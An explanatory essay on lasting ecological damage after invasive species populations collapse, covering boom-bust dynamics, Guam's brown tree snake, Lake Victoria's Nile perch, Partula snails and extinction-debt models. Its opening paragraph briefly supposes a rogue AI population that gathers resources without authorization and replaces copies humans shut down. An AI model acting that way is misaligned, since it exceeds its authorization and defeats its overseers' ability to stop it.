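# Lasting damage after an invasive population collapses

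## What a population collapse does and does not undo

An invasive species is a plant, animal or microbe that people have carried beyond its natural range and that has settled and spread in the new place. Some invasive populations grow explosively and then collapse after a few years or decades, but the ecosystem often stays changed. Native species may have disappeared, the soil may hold more nitrogen, and other newcomers may have taken the vacant ground. Ecologists call a change that an invader caused and that persists after the invader has declined or gone a legacy effect. People concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence have asked whether a rogue AI population might also peak and fade yet leave lasting harm. Such a population would consist of many copies of AI agents that run and acquire resources without human authorization and can replace copies that humans shut down.

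Ecologists disagree on whether to define invasive species by their spread or by the harm they do. Under the European Union's 2014 regulation, an alien species is invasive if its introduction or spread threatens biodiversity and the ecosystem services that depend on it. In *The impacts of biological invasions*, Haubrock, Everts and colleagues (2025) object that many species have never had an impact assessment, and that pollution, habitat change and a warming climate often make it hard to tell which damage a given species caused. They would define invasiveness by the capacity to spread instead. This definition is practical after a population collapses because it separates whether the invader is still present from whether its damage remains.

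"Impact" is a fairly neutral term in this literature. In *Expanding invasive species impact assessments to the ecosystem level with EEICAT*, Carneiro, Pincheira-Donoso and colleagues (2026) define it as a measurable change, whether good or bad, that an invasive species causes in the properties of an ecosystem. For example, zebra mussels, small freshwater shellfish that have invaded many lakes and rivers, can reduce the number of native mussel species while also making the water clearer and helping water plants to grow. Both changes count as impacts, and they may not fade at the same speed if the zebra mussel population collapses.

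### The four phases of a boom-bust

The standard account of these collapses comes from Strayer, D'Antonio and colleagues (2017), in *Boom-bust dynamics in biological invasions*. In what they term a solitary boom-bust, a population rises rapidly from a low level or zero, then drops rapidly and stays far below its peak. They divide the course into four phases:

- pre-boom: the time before the species arrives, plus any lag during which it is present but rare
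- boom: the population increases rapidly
- bust: the population falls rapidly
- post-bust: the population persists below its peak, though not necessarily at a constant level, or drops to zero

A population can also boom and bust repeatedly, at regular or irregular intervals, and a short record may not show which pattern is under way.

The African jewelfish in Everglades National Park, Florida, went through all four phases in about two decades. *Do community changes persist after irruptive population dynamics?* (Flood, Loftus and Trexler, 2024) reports that the fish entered the park in 2000 and stayed scarce for twelve years. Its density then rose 25-fold in a single year, and by 2016 it made up between a quarter and a half of all fish biomass. By 2018 the population had fallen substantially.

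How far must a population fall to count as a bust? One survey of the literature required a drop of at least 90% in less than 30 years; a later study of non-native birds required the same drop within ten. Strayer and colleagues decline to set any general number, because a tree and a water flea live on such different timescales that no single rate would suit both. They do insist that each study state its own criterion beforehand. Most quantitative studies simply compare the highest count with a later low one, and this is a poor method. Any noisy series has a highest point with lower points after it, so the comparison turns up busts even where there are none, as Strayer and colleagues showed with simulated populations that had merely grown and levelled off. Longer records and smoothing reduce the error. They also describe a measure that compares averages:

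B = (mean of the earlier counts − mean of the later counts) / mean of the earlier counts

B measures how far the average population has fallen. It is 0 if the average has not changed, 1 if the population has gone extinct, and negative if it has grown. Even this measure can exaggerate a bust if the researcher uses the observed peak as the starting point. If the bust is only an artefact of noisy counting, what looks like a legacy effect is ordinary damage from an invader that is still present.

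It is also unclear how common busts are. Some of the field's best-known authors have called spontaneous crashes a minor phenomenon, and others have called them common. The public seems more certain, since an overwhelming majority in a Dutch survey believed that nature tends to return to its original state after an invasion. Strayer and colleagues think it unwise for managers to do nothing on that assumption, although waiting could often save money if it were true.

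### Why populations collapse, and why the cause matters

Little can be inferred about the cause of a bust from the bust alone. Of the 56 papers on boom-busts in non-native populations that Strayer and colleagues reviewed, only 16 demonstrated a cause, while 35 hypothesized one. The cause is important to identify because it strongly affects what remains afterwards.

The usual explanation for a collapse is that natural enemies begin to attack the invader. An invader often arrives without the predators, parasites and diseases of its home range, so its population grows quickly. Later, those enemies arrive too, or local ones learn or evolve to attack it. This kind of collapse may last, which helps native species that are still present and able to grow back. But increasing attacks do not always reduce a population. In the Hudson River, the yearly death rate of zebra mussels rose from 46% to more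 than 99% over the first 20 years of the invasion, partly because blue crabs ate them. The number of mussels did not fall, because enough young ones settled to replace those that died.

Other invaders use up or spoil their own habitat. Smooth cordgrass in the Yangtze estuary spread for five years and then declined, because its beds trapped sediment and rose until the tide covered them for less and less of the day. Some invasive earthworms in north-eastern North America may boom and bust as they eat through the dead leaves on the forest floor. In such cases the invader declines because the site has already changed, so the old ecosystem is unlikely to return at once.

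A later invader can also displace an earlier one. The quagga mussel spreads more slowly than its relative the zebra mussel but usually outcompetes it. Across much of the Great Lakes, this replacement vastly increased the total number of invasive mussels and their effects, so the zebra mussel's collapse brought no relief. *Larger lakes are hit harder and longer by Dreissena invasion* (2026) reports a similar contrast among lakes whose waters mix many times a year. Where only zebra mussels had invaded, plankton partly recovered 8 to 15 years after the mussels arrived, but the recovery stopped and the effects grew stronger where quagga mussels followed.

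People also cause busts by trapping, poisoning, harvesting or releasing a natural enemy. Harvesting may keep a population low only while the harvesting continues, whereas a natural enemy that establishes itself can keep it low permanently. Strayer and colleagues caution that when people have suppressed a population, its decline is not evidence that it would have gone away on its own.

### Impact and abundance

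The belief that damage disappears with the invader has a simple formula behind it. The National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) gives it in the form that ecologists commonly use:

I = R × A × E

The formula I = R × A × E gives an invader's total impact (I) as the area it occupies (R), times its abundance within that area (A), times the effect of each individual or unit of living mass (E). If a hypothetical crayfish occupies 10 square kilometres of lake bed at 200 animals per square kilometre, and each eats 5 snails a day, the impact is 10 × 200 × 5, or 10,000 snails a day. If the density falls to 2 per square kilometre, the impact falls to 100 snails a day. At zero density the impact is also zero, so the formula implies that a complete collapse always means complete recovery.

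The arithmetic is right about the snails eaten per day, but it omits the snails already eaten because it uses only the present values of R, A and E. A lake with no crayfish today gets the same score whether it never had any or lost them last week after 30 years. Whether the snails return depends on other things, such as whether any survived and whether the plants they live on are still there.

The formula has problems even as a description of present impact, and the National Research Council lists several of them. The effect of an individual, E, is hard to measure and has seldom been measured. R, A and E are not independent, since species that are locally abundant also tend to be widespread. Several invaders at once may strengthen or weaken each other's effects. E may also change with density. Japanese stiltgrass, an invasive grass of North American forests, has shown little effect on many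 site conditions until it covers about 40% of the ground. If the same threshold held as cover fell, a moderate decline would bring most of the benefit of eradication.

An invasive population's effects can be larger or smaller than expected from its numbers. In the Hudson River between 1993 and 2013, the density of invasive mussels explained less than 1% of the variation in the mass of zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that suffered when the mussels first arrived. Strayer and colleagues attribute this weak relationship to changes in the mussels' body size.

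The main things the formula omits about lasting damage are time lags, hysteresis and irreversible loss. Impacts can be slow both to appear and to fade. Soto (2024), in *Divergent temporal responses of native macroinvertebrate communities*, pooled long records of small animals such as insect larvae and snails in European fresh waters and found that non-native species' effects were often benign in the first five years and mostly negative later. On land, Thakur, Gu and colleagues (2025) combined 775 studies and found that invasive plants reduced native plant diversity more strongly the longer they had been present, while their effects on the chemical and physical properties of soil tended to weaken. So a collapse after 50 years probably leaves more to repair than one after five, even if the population peaked at the same size. A lag can also outlast the invader, as in extinction debt, where species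 are still present but will die out because of changes that have already happened.

Hysteresis means that a change reverses only when the pressure falls well below the level that caused it, so a partial collapse of the invader's population may produce no visible recovery. Loss is irreversible if the last population of a native species has gone, because the invader's decline cannot bring it back.

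### Three outcomes after a bust

The least troubling outcome is delayed recovery. In lakes where the invasive rusty crayfish had been declining for 33 years, water plants returned to the abundance and variety found in lakes with few crayfish. Snails, which need the plants for habitat, also increased but lagged behind the plants, according to Flood and colleagues' summary.

Elsewhere the ecosystem recovers only with intervention. Cutting down invasive lodgepole pines improves physical conditions, but in *Beyond Control*, Fuentes‐Lillo (2026) found that the pines' lasting effects still strongly held back the return of biodiversity in two ecosystems. Fuentes‐Lillo concluded that managers must add further restoration work to the felling. The findings are stronger evidence that felling was not enough than that the further work will succeed.

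In the remaining cases, the damage is permanent. Some non-native species interbreed with a rarer native relative until no pure natives remain. The National Research Council counted three species on the United States endangered list that had gone extinct this way since the Endangered Species Act became law. Removing every invader would not bring the lost species back. Carneiro and colleagues propose a classification that calls a large but reversible impact "major" and an irreversible one "massive", its highest category.

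In the field, a slow recovery and a failed one look alike for a long time. *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* (2025) examined New Zealand islands from which people had eradicated invasive mammals 7 to 32 years earlier. It measured a heavy form of nitrogen that marks the nutrients seabirds bring ashore. Levels on these islands were generally between those on invaded and never-invaded islands. An earlier study had predicted full recovery in roughly 28 to 39 years, depending on whether one measured plants, spiders or soil. But islands cleared earlier did not have significantly higher levels than those cleared more recently, so the islands may be recovering slowly or may have stopped partway.

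Whether the community seems to have recovered also depends on what one measures. An earlier analysis of the Everglades data found that, after the jewelfish bust, several native fishes had returned to the densities expected from water conditions. Flood and colleagues compared the relative abundances of all the native fishes and found that the community of 2018 to 2021 still resembled that of the boom years rather than that of any earlier period. Four years is too short to tell which of the three outcomes this is.

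### Removals and natural declines

Much of what ecologists know about legacy effects comes from places where people removed the invader. In *Gone but Not Forgotten?*, an early review that framed the subject for plants, Corbin and D'Antonio (2012) started from the problem that removal alone often failed to restore a site. They gathered evidence of legacies in plant communities, soil life, soil chemistry and soil structure. They judged legacies especially likely where the invader had wiped out resident species locally, altered the supply of resources such as nutrients, or acted together with other pressures such as changed land use, acid rain and climate change. Later work has kept this emphasis. Judging by their titles, the 46 studies behind *Leaving a trace*, a 2026 meta-analysis of legacy effects, deal overwhelmingly with plants and soils; eleven titles mention a removal, clearing or eradication,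 and none mentions a natural collapse.

Removing an invader is faster than a natural bust, and it disturbs the site. *Invasion Shadows* (Tekiela and Barney 2017) describes an experiment at three forest sites in Virginia, where the researchers pulled Japanese stiltgrass by hand from small plots every June, weeded out new seedlings in July, and compared the plots over three years with invaded and uninvaded ones. Overall, soil and light conditions moved towards those of uninvaded forest within the first year and then stopped, with more than half of the individual measures still close to invaded levels. The cleared plots ended up with two to three more plant species than uninvaded forest, many of them weeds, and the resulting community resembled neither the invaded nor the uninvaded plots. Tekiela and Barney could not tell whether the new species were responding to the loss of a competitor, to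 the extra light and moisture, or to the weeding itself. Only the weeding is specific to removal. A natural decline could also reduce competition and increase light and moisture, though probably more gradually.

Removal studies may overstate the lasting effects of a natural collapse where the disturbance from removal lets weeds in. They may also understate those effects, because pulling up a healthy young stand does not reproduce a salt marsh that cordgrass has raised above the reach of the tides, and carrying away hand-weeded plants removes whatever their decay would have added to the soil.

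Direct evidence on natural declines would settle some of this, but Flood and colleagues describe such declines as poorly studied and seldom documented. Many of the existing records are short. Of the 54 boom-bust papers whose study length Strayer and colleagues could establish, 22 covered ten years or less. That may be long enough to record a population's decline, but it is seldom long enough to follow what happens to the ecosystem afterwards.

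## Species lost during the boom

An invasive species can drive a native species extinct during a population peak of a few years. The invader eats, infects or outcompetes a native species that has no defence or refuge, so deaths outnumber births year after year, in the worst cases until none are left.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the last few survivors. Let N be the number of natives, and λ the number alive next year for each one alive now, counting both survivors and young:

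N next year = λ × N this year

Suppose an invader holds a native species' annual growth rate, λ, at 0.2. A population of 10,000 falls to 2,000, then to 400, 80, 16 and 3, and dies out in the sixth year. If the invader then crashes and λ rises to 1.2, the population stays at zero because no animals are left to breed. If 50 animals had survived somewhere the invader could not reach, the same growth rate would have brought the population back to 10,000 in about 29 years.

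An invasive predator is more likely to drive a prey species extinct if it has other food, because its numbers then stay high while the vulnerable species dwindles. A predator that eats only one species usually runs short of food before it finds the last individual. Invaders can also kill native species in ways other than predation. Cane toads, for example, poison the native predators that try to eat them. Some species survive the invader's peak and die out years later, but many of the best-known losses happened while the invader was still abundant.

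A "lost" species can be in any of these conditions:

- global extinction: no member of the species is alive anywhere. If some live on in captivity, the species is "extinct in the wild".
- loss from one site: the species has gone from one place but lives elsewhere, so neighbours may recolonize if they can reach the site and survive there.
- functional extinction: some individuals remain, but too few to do the species' ecological work, such as spreading seeds.

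### The brown tree snake on Guam

Military cargo probably carried the brown tree snake, a climbing predator that hunts at night, to the Pacific island of Guam soon after the Second World War. It took until the 1980s to spread across the island. *Origin and Population Growth of the Brown Tree Snake* (Rodda, Fritts and Conry, 1992) found that numbers in each area peaked a decade or more after the snake arrived. At one northern site, the paper estimated about 100 snakes per hectare in 1985 and about 30% of that by 1988. The paper warned that the fall might not last, because numbers in central Guam, which the snake had overrun decades earlier, still fluctuated and sometimes passed 50 per hectare.

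A later account, *Recent recovery and expansion of Guam's locally endangered Såli (Micronesian Starling)* by Pollock, Kastner and colleagues, puts the peak in the early 1990s. It reports that snake densities then fell from 50–100 per hectare or more to 25–50 by the end of the decade, which still left one to two million snakes on the island. On either account, the decline is well short of the 90% that some researchers require for a bust. The snakes therefore remain a very common predator of Guam's birds.

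The number of bird species lost on Guam depends on which birds a study includes. Rogers, Buhle and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of an invasive predator cascade to plants via mutualism disruption*, count ten of the island's twelve native forest birds as completely gone and the other two as functionally extinct, while Pollock and colleagues count nine of eleven as gone. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake*, which covers nearly all resident birds and not only forest species, concludes that twelve species probably no longer breed on the main island and that eight more declined by at least 90%, either across the island or in the north.

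These birds include examples of every kind of loss. The Guam flycatcher lived nowhere else and is extinct. The Guam kingfisher, or sihek, also lived only on Guam but survives because biologists took the last birds into captivity. The rufous fantail has gone from Guam but still lives on the nearby islands of Rota, Tinian and Saipan. In principle it could recolonize Guam, though any arrivals would face the snakes. The Micronesian starling fell from roughly 17,000 birds in 1981 to between 60 and 120 in the early 1990s, most of them on an air base in the north. With so few left, the starlings could do almost nothing for the island's forests.

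The snakes stayed numerous after eating most of the birds because they had other prey. In their native range, few young snakes survive because little of the prey is small enough for them. Guam has many more small lizards, both native and introduced, and the National Academies suggest that this food removes that limit on the snake population. Research that the United States Geological Survey (USGS) summarized in 2026 fits this explanation. USGS researchers followed marked snakes for many years and found that the population grew rapidly when prey was abundant. Removing snakes slowed the growth, but it rebounded within a year.

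Sustained trapping has done more to help starlings. Managers have controlled snakes around the air base since 1993, and by 2018 Pollock and colleagues found 15 times as many starlings there as in the early 1990s. They estimated that the whole island had about 1,400, only about 8% of the estimate for 1981. The starlings feed in the forest by day but return to the built-up part of the base to roost. More than 90% of the birds on the base were adult or nearly adult, a sign that snakes still kill most of the young.

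### Forests without birds

About 70% of Guam's tree species bear fleshy fruits adapted for birds to eat and disperse. To measure how the loss of birds affected the trees, Rogers and colleagues compared Guam with Rota, Tinian and Saipan, which still have fruit-eating birds. They measured each step from fruit to seedling separately for two common native trees, *Psychotria mariana* and *Premna serratifolia*. A simple count of seedlings would have been misleading because Guam also has the most introduced deer, pigs and other hoofed animals of the four islands, and these eat young plants.

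In one nursery experiment, seeds that birds had probably eaten and passed were two to four times as likely to germinate as seeds in whole fruits. Removing the pulp by hand did not have the same effect, so passage through a bird probably does more than remove the pulp, perhaps by wearing down the seed coat.

Researchers hung 221 traps for each tree species in the forests of the four islands and mapped the nearby parent trees to see how far seeds travelled. On Guam, the average *Psychotria* seed landed 0.73 metres from its parent, compared with 5.37 metres on the islands with birds. For *Premna*, the distances were 1.18 and 8.19 metres. At least 94% of both species' seeds on Guam fell beneath the parent's own canopy, compared with 26% and 40% on the other islands. Distance from the parent matters because the fungi and insects that attack a tree species gather around its adults. When the researchers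 planted seedlings near and far from adult trees, those farther away survived better on every island.

In a model combining the steps, the loss of birds reduced the number of new seedlings by an estimated 61–72% for *Psychotria* and 87–92% for *Premna*. These are calculations for a single isolated tree, not counts of missing seedlings, and they cover only two of about 45 native tree species, both small-seeded. The *Psychotria* figure is probably too low because it leaves out any effect of distance on germination.

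The damage extends to places where forest might otherwise grow back. *Natural Experiment Demonstrates That Bird Loss Leads to Cessation of Dispersal* (Caves, Jennings and colleagues, 2013) found that without birds, native seeds no longer travelled from intact forest into degraded forest. In Hawaii and New Zealand, introduced birds now disperse some of the seeds that lost native birds once did. *Seed dispersal as an ecosystem service* reports that this has not happened on Guam, and links the loss of fruit-eating birds there to a decline in the island's wild chilli peppers.

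Insect-eating birds disappeared too, and spiders seem to have benefited. For *‘Natural experiment’ Demonstrates Top-Down Control of Spiders by Birds* (2012), Rogers, Hille Ris Lambers and colleagues walked 70 transects on the same four islands and counted every occupied web within a metre of the line and up to two metres above the ground.

| Season | Webs per 10 m on Guam | Webs per 10 m on islands with birds | Ratio |
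|---|---|---|---|
| Wet (2007) | 18.4 | 0.45 | about 40 to 1 |
| Dry (2008) | 26.2 | 11.4 | 2.3 to 1 |

The lower figure in the wet-season ratio is based on only 42 webs in 930 metres of forest. In tropical experiments that kept birds away with netting, spiders were on average only 1.4 times as dense as in the open. Those experiments usually covered a single branch for a few months, which is too small an area and too short a time for a spider population to respond fully. Birds eat spiders, compete with them for insects and take their webs to build nests, and the survey could not separate these effects. Nobody had counted spiders on Guam before the snake came, so some of the difference may come from other features of the island, such as its higher rainfall. *Landscape-level bird loss increases the prevalence of honeydew-producing insects and non-native ants* compares Guam with Rota and Saipan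 and reports the further effect named in its title. Almost all the ants in that study were species that people had introduced.

### The Nile perch in Lake Victoria

Lake Victoria in East Africa had about 500 species of haplochromine cichlids, small fish that had evolved there within 15,000 years and lived nowhere else. People introduced the Nile perch, a large predatory fish, after catches of native food fish declined. *Was Lates Late?* records a secret release in Uganda in 1954 and official ones in the early 1960s, including 35 part-grown fish and 339 fingerlings at Entebbe. Little seemed to change for about two decades. Then, between 1982 and 1985, Nile perch replaced most native species in Uganda's catches, and by 1987 they had done the same in Tanzania. Researchers have long disputed what triggered the boom.

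In the Mwanza Gulf, at the Tanzanian end of the lake, an hour of bottom trawling once caught an average of 1,140 kilograms of haplochromines. In the 1980s the fish almost vanished from all but the shallower waters, according to *Two new species of zooplanktivorous haplochromine cichlids from Lake Victoria, Tanzania*. Biologists caught one of the paper's two new species only in 1985 and 1986, in a single gulf, and formally described it later. Other species may have disappeared before anyone recorded them, so every total is an estimate. The usual figure is more than 200 extinct species, or about 40%.

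*Severe Bottleneck Impacted the Genomic Structure of Egg-Eating Cichlids in Lake Victoria* attributes the extinctions to the perch, whereas *Tropical fish in a warming world* attributes them to it "at least in part". Nutrient pollution became obvious across the lake during the same years. Extra nutrients feed algae, which cloud the water and use up oxygen as they decay. Fishing had depleted the larger native food fish before the perch became common. The perch boom and the pollution coincided so closely that it is impossible to tell from their dates how much each contributed.

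Sustained heavy fishing reduced perch yields in Lake Victoria and in the much smaller Lake Nabugabo, and some native fish increased again in both. Yields are only a rough guide to how many perch there were, but the return of native fish in two lakes suggests that perch had been suppressing the native species that survived. It is weaker evidence about what killed the species that never came back, since pollution and predation together may have eliminated species that could have survived either one alone.

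*Strong species structure but weak geographical structure in demersal Lake Victoria cichlids* reports that the Mwanza Gulf lost about 40% of its haplochromine species and that only some of these recovered during the 1990s. The makeup of the fish community in 2014 also differed from that of the old one. Of six bottom-living species that the researchers caught, at least four ate mainly algae and decaying matter, and another seems to have changed its diet.

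The returning fish also differ genetically. Researchers can estimate past population sizes from the genetic variation among living fish, because a small population loses many of its rarer gene variants. Using this method, *Severe Bottleneck* found sharp declines in four cichlid species that began in the 1970s or 1980s, followed by a rebound in the 1990s and 2000s. Two of the four feed on the eggs and young of other fish, and one of those, the "matumbi hunter", had the most severe decline. Population growth alone does not restore lost gene variants, so a count of fish would miss part of the damage.

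### The rosy wolfsnail and the Partula tree snails

Of the three invaders, the rosy wolfsnail left the clearest record of cause and effect. It is a fast-breeding snail that hunts other snails by following their slime trails. People released it on Tahiti in 1974 and on nearby Moorea in 1977 to control the giant African snail, a farm pest. The attempt failed, and the wolfsnail instead attacked *Partula*, a group of small native tree snails. French Polynesia's Society Islands had 51 species of *Partula*, nearly all of them found on only one island each.

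Gerlach (2026), in *Extinction accounts*, reports that biologists first surveyed the wolfsnail on Moorea in 1980 and that it had spread widely by 1982. In 1986 the only *Partula* they could find there were in one valley that the wolfsnail had not yet reached, and six months later those were gone too. On the island of Huahine, *Partula* were abundant in 1991, almost eliminated by 1994 and probably extinct by 1997.

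*Partula* had survived heavy losses before. Islanders made necklaces from about 250 shells each, and the biologist Henry Crampton and his successors collected hundreds of thousands of snails for research. But the necklace makers took only adults, leaving the young to mature, and the scientists collected from small areas. Wolfsnails ate every age group throughout the islands. In most of the species that vanished, a snail bore only about 10 to 25 young a year, too few to replace the dead. Gerlach calculated that in 1992 the wolfsnails on a hectare of the island of Raiatea could eat at least 45,450 *Partula* a year. The highest density before the invasion was 36,667 per hectare, so the wolfsnails could have eaten them all in less than a year.

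At least 39 of the 51 species did not survive the invasion in the wild. Ten of these lived on in captivity, which leaves at least 29 extinct.

The wolfsnail has since declined on all the Society Islands, but another introduced predator, the New Guinea flatworm, is now the main threat to the tree snails. Since 2004, surveyors have found eight species of *Partula* and related tree snails in 35 valleys on Tahiti, and three species in 11 valleys on Moorea. Some survivors live high in the trees or on mountains that few wolfsnails reached, and some bear more young than the species that vanished. On Moorea, one population returned to its pre-invasion density by 2012 and then thinned out, probably because the snails moved elsewhere.

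Gerlach argues that the survivors persist as scattered groups that disappear from one spot and reappear in another. The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. A statistical analysis of the monitoring data showed no significant link between predators and tree snails, but many visits yielded no tree snails, so the analysis could easily have missed a real link.

Less is known about how the loss of *Partula* affected the forests. The snails fed on dead plant matter and on the algae, fungi and bacteria that grow on leaves. Gerlach calls this role vital and still unfilled, and notes that the forests' health has deteriorated since the snails died out. But a reintroduction study he led, published the same year, acknowledges that nobody ever studied the snails' ecological importance. The case for knock-on damage is therefore much weaker here than on Guam.

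### Captive breeding and return to the wild

If a species survives in captivity, its loss from the wild may be reversible. The best recent evidence comes from Gerlach, Aberdeen and colleagues (2026), in *Re-establishment of Partula tohiveana tree snails in French Polynesia*. *P. tohiveana* had been extinct in the wild for about 40 years, and its captive population had once fallen to four snails. From 2016 the team released captive-bred snails on Moorea almost every year, marking each shell with a dab of paint so that they could recognise wild-born snails by their unmarked shells. In September 2024 they found four unmarked adults and 13 unmarked young at the main release site, and a year later they found one 10 metres outside it.

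That was the first time anyone had re-established an invertebrate that was extinct in the wild. The predators were still present, which suggests that an invader's decline can make a return possible without eradication. But the researchers call it "merely the first step towards full recovery", and 17 snails is a very small population. Most groups from other releases disappeared after a few months. The effort continues, and a zoo mailed 500 *Partula* to Tahiti in 2026 (Bassi, 2026, *500 snails mailed to Tahiti to reclaim their natural habitat*).

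The sihek, Guam's kingfisher, is at an earlier stage. Biologists rescued the last 29 birds in the 1980s, and only 16 of them bred (Hagi, *Guam kingfishers, extinct in the wild, breed at Smithsonian facility*, 2026). By September 2026 about 150 were alive. In 2024 the recovery programme released nine on Palmyra Atoll, a snake-free nature reserve about 5,900 kilometres from Guam. All nine survived their first year, although the programme had expected to lose half, and some laid eggs (Diario UNO, *Por primera vez en casi 40 años*, 2026). But in July 2026 the programme was still hoping for its first chick hatched outside human care (CBS News, *How 4 chicks at the National Aviary are helping*, 2026). More birds were due to follow, including one from Oregon (Z100 Portland, *Rare Oregon Zoo Bird Headed For Wild Release*, November 2026).

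The Guam rail, a ground-living bird, has done better. Gerlach and colleagues include it among ten animals that conservationists have successfully returned to the wild. Its introduction sites include Rota, which has no known snake population and lies outside the bird's natural range.

To rescue a species this way, people must first collect live animals before the last wild ones die, which can depend on luck. Nine *Partula* species were already in laboratories because geneticists had been studying them since the 1960s. The animals must then breed in captivity for decades. Sihek are territorial, so keepers house possible mates side by side, watch them from behind screens and separate pairs that fight. Finally, the animals need a place to live where predators will not kill them faster than they breed. In 1995 conservationists released *Partula* into a fenced reserve on Moorea, where the snails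 bred, but wolfsnails kept getting in and the attempt failed. For Guam, this last requirement is the hardest to meet, because as of 2023 nobody was known to have eradicated an invasive snake population from more than one hectare.

Even a successful rescue restores only part of what the invader destroyed. It cannot bring back the Guam flycatcher, the *Partula* species that nobody collected in time, or the genetic variation lost with the wild populations. Nor does it necessarily restore lost ecological functions. The sihek eats insects, lizards and other small animals, so returning it to Guam would not restore seed dispersal for the island's trees. That would require fruit-eating birds, and several of the fruit-eating species that Guam lost still live on nearby islands. Rogers and colleagues suggest reintroducing them to selected areas where fences, traps and poison can keep snake numbers down.

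## Extinctions that are still to come

An invader's boom can cause a native species to die out years or centuries later, because the surviving members produce too few young or because the species loses old sites faster than it settles new ones. These delayed losses make up the extinction debt. Chen and Shen (2017), in *A general framework for predicting delayed responses of ecological communities to habitat loss*, define the debt as the number of species present just after the damage minus the number that will remain once the community stabilizes. If a hillside still has 40 native plant species but can sustain only 31, its debt is nine species.

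The delay has two main causes, according to a review by Figueiredo (2019): individuals may live a long time, and scattered populations may keep a species going for a while in poor conditions. On Guam, for example, adult trees still stand in forests where the loss of birds has sharply reduced the number of new seedlings. Nobody knows whether any of those tree species will die out, but the forest could look much the same for decades either way. Long-lived, rare and specialized species that seldom colonize new places are the most prone to extinction debts, according to *Multiscale Threats Shape the Occurrence Dynamics of a Threatened Aquatic Salamander*.

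If the invader's population collapses before the last members of a native species die, that species may still avoid extinction. Whether it does depends on how far and how soon the invader declines, and on whether the native species can use the habitat the invader vacates.

### A model of patches

A simple model makes these conditions precise. It treats a landscape as a large number of equal patches, each of which either holds a population of the native species or does not. Local populations die out from time to time, and seeds or animals from occupied patches start new ones. The model follows the share of patches occupied:

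dp/dt = cp(1 − D − p) − ep

- p is the share of all patches that the native occupies.
- c is the colonization rate: the number of new populations each occupied patch would found in a year if all the others were empty and usable.
- e is the local extinction rate, or the fraction of occupied patches that lose their population each year.
- D is the share of patches that the invader has taken and the native cannot use.

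The term 1 − D − p is the share of patches that are empty and open to the native, so the first part of the equation gives the patches the native gains each year and the second part gives those it loses. Without the invader (D = 0), this is the Levins model. Amarasekare (1998) points out in *Allee Effects in Metapopulation Dynamics* that this model has the same form as the standard equation for a population that grows until it reaches a limit.

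When the native is rare, p is close to zero and the equation reduces to dp/dt = p[c(1 − D) − e]. The native can then increase only if c(1 − D) is greater than e, which gives the survival condition:

1 − D > e/c

If the condition holds, the native species settles at an occupancy of p = 1 − D − e/c. If the condition fails, the species loses patches faster than it gains them and declines to zero, however many it starts with.

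A hypothetical plant has a colonization rate c of 0.1 a year and a local extinction rate e of 0.04 a year. The ratio e/c is 0.4, so before the invasion the plant occupies 60% of the patches. An invader then takes 70% of the patches at random and kills the plant there, which immediately cuts the plant's occupancy from 60% to 18% of all patches. The plant needs more than 40% of the patches to be usable, and only 30% still are, so it will eventually die out. A botanist who surveyed only the uninvaded patches just after the invasion would still find it in 60% of them, the same share as before.

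The decline is slow. With these numbers the equation becomes dp/dt = −0.01p − 0.1p², and its solution is:

p = 1 / (15.56e^(0.01t) − 10)

Here t is the time in years since the invasion, and the e in the exponent is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the extinction rate. The table gives the plant's occupancy at several dates. The last column shows how long the plant would take to return to 30% of patches, half its old range, if the invader vanished on that date and left every patch usable.

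| Years since invasion | Patches occupied | Years to regain half the old range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 14 |
| 50 | 6.4% | 35 |
| 100 | 3.1% | 49 |
| 200 | 1.0% | 69 |

In this model, a complete bust cancels the extinction debt even if it comes after 200 years, though a later bust means a longer recovery. A partial bust may not be enough, because the plant can survive only if the invader falls below 60% of the patches. A fall from 70% to 65% would only slow the plant's decline, while a fall to 50% would let it persist in about 10% of the patches.

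The equation underestimates the risk of extinction at very small numbers because it lets p shrink forever without reaching zero. Suppose the invader vanishes when the plant is down to 1% of a 100-patch landscape, which is a single patch. Each year, that patch has about a 4% chance of losing its population and about a 10% chance of founding another. The loss may well come first, and even if it doesn't, the next few patches can also fail. The overall chance that the plant dies out is about e/c, or 40%, even with the invader gone. With six patches left, the chance is below 1%. If gains and losses are random from the start, a plant that began with 18 of the 100 patches is more likely than not to be extinct before year 200. In a small landscape, a bust after 50 years would almost certainly save the plant, but one after 200 years would probably come too late.

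The model also assumes that all patches are equally good and equally easy to reach. It assumes that the invader changes only D, although real invaders can also change c and e.

### Native flowers in Californian grassland

The best-known attempt to measure an extinction debt from an invasion comes from California. Plants from the Mediterranean region dominate nearly all of the state's original 9.2 million hectares of grassland, according to Seabloom and colleagues. Many native species have disappeared from the more fertile ground and survive in refuges, or refugia, on hummocks of serpentine soil too poor in nutrients for most of the Mediterranean plants to invade.

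Gilbert and Levine (2013), in *Plant invasions and extinction debts*, asked whether natives confined to refuges like these could persist. At the Sedgwick Reserve near Santa Barbara, they sowed several native species, including the small yellow flower *Lasthenia californica*, among both native and introduced grasses and tracked the plants' growth. The seedlings generally did poorly where introduced grasses such as wild oats dominated, and in one plot no native flowers came up, as Live Science's *Survival Odds Grim for Native Plants Fighting Invaders* reported. Gilbert and Levine then used the field results in a mathematical model of how populations in a network of refuges die out and re-establish.

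They found that the grasses had made the natives' long-term survival much less likely in two ways. The refuges had become smaller, so they produced less seed and their populations were more likely to die out. The ground between the refuges had also become harder to cross, so fewer seeds reached an empty refuge. In terms of the patch model, the grasses had raised e and lowered c as well as increasing D.

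An earlier conference summary of the research, Gilbert and Levine (2010), in *Transforming Landscapes*, includes estimates of how much the invasion reduced colonization. Before the invasion, native plants also grew on the ground between the better patches. Many of these were "sink" populations, which would die out without seed from elsewhere, but they produced some seed of their own and helped their species spread. According to the model's estimates, losing these populations cut colonization by up to 90% for some species. A 90% cut would eventually drive the hypothetical plant above to extinction even if the invader took none of its patches, because e/c would rise from 0.4 to 4.

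Good habitat produced up to three times as much seed as poor habitat, and the grasses had invaded the good habitat most heavily, so counting the patches that remain understates the harm. In an OurAmazingPlanet story carried by its sister site Live Science, Gilbert said that natives seem to do well in the refuges only because the conditions there are so bad for the invaders.

The extinctions predicted by the model could take hundreds of years. *Plant invasions and extinction debts* concludes that in many parts of the world, too little time has passed since the invasions for their full effect on native plants to show.

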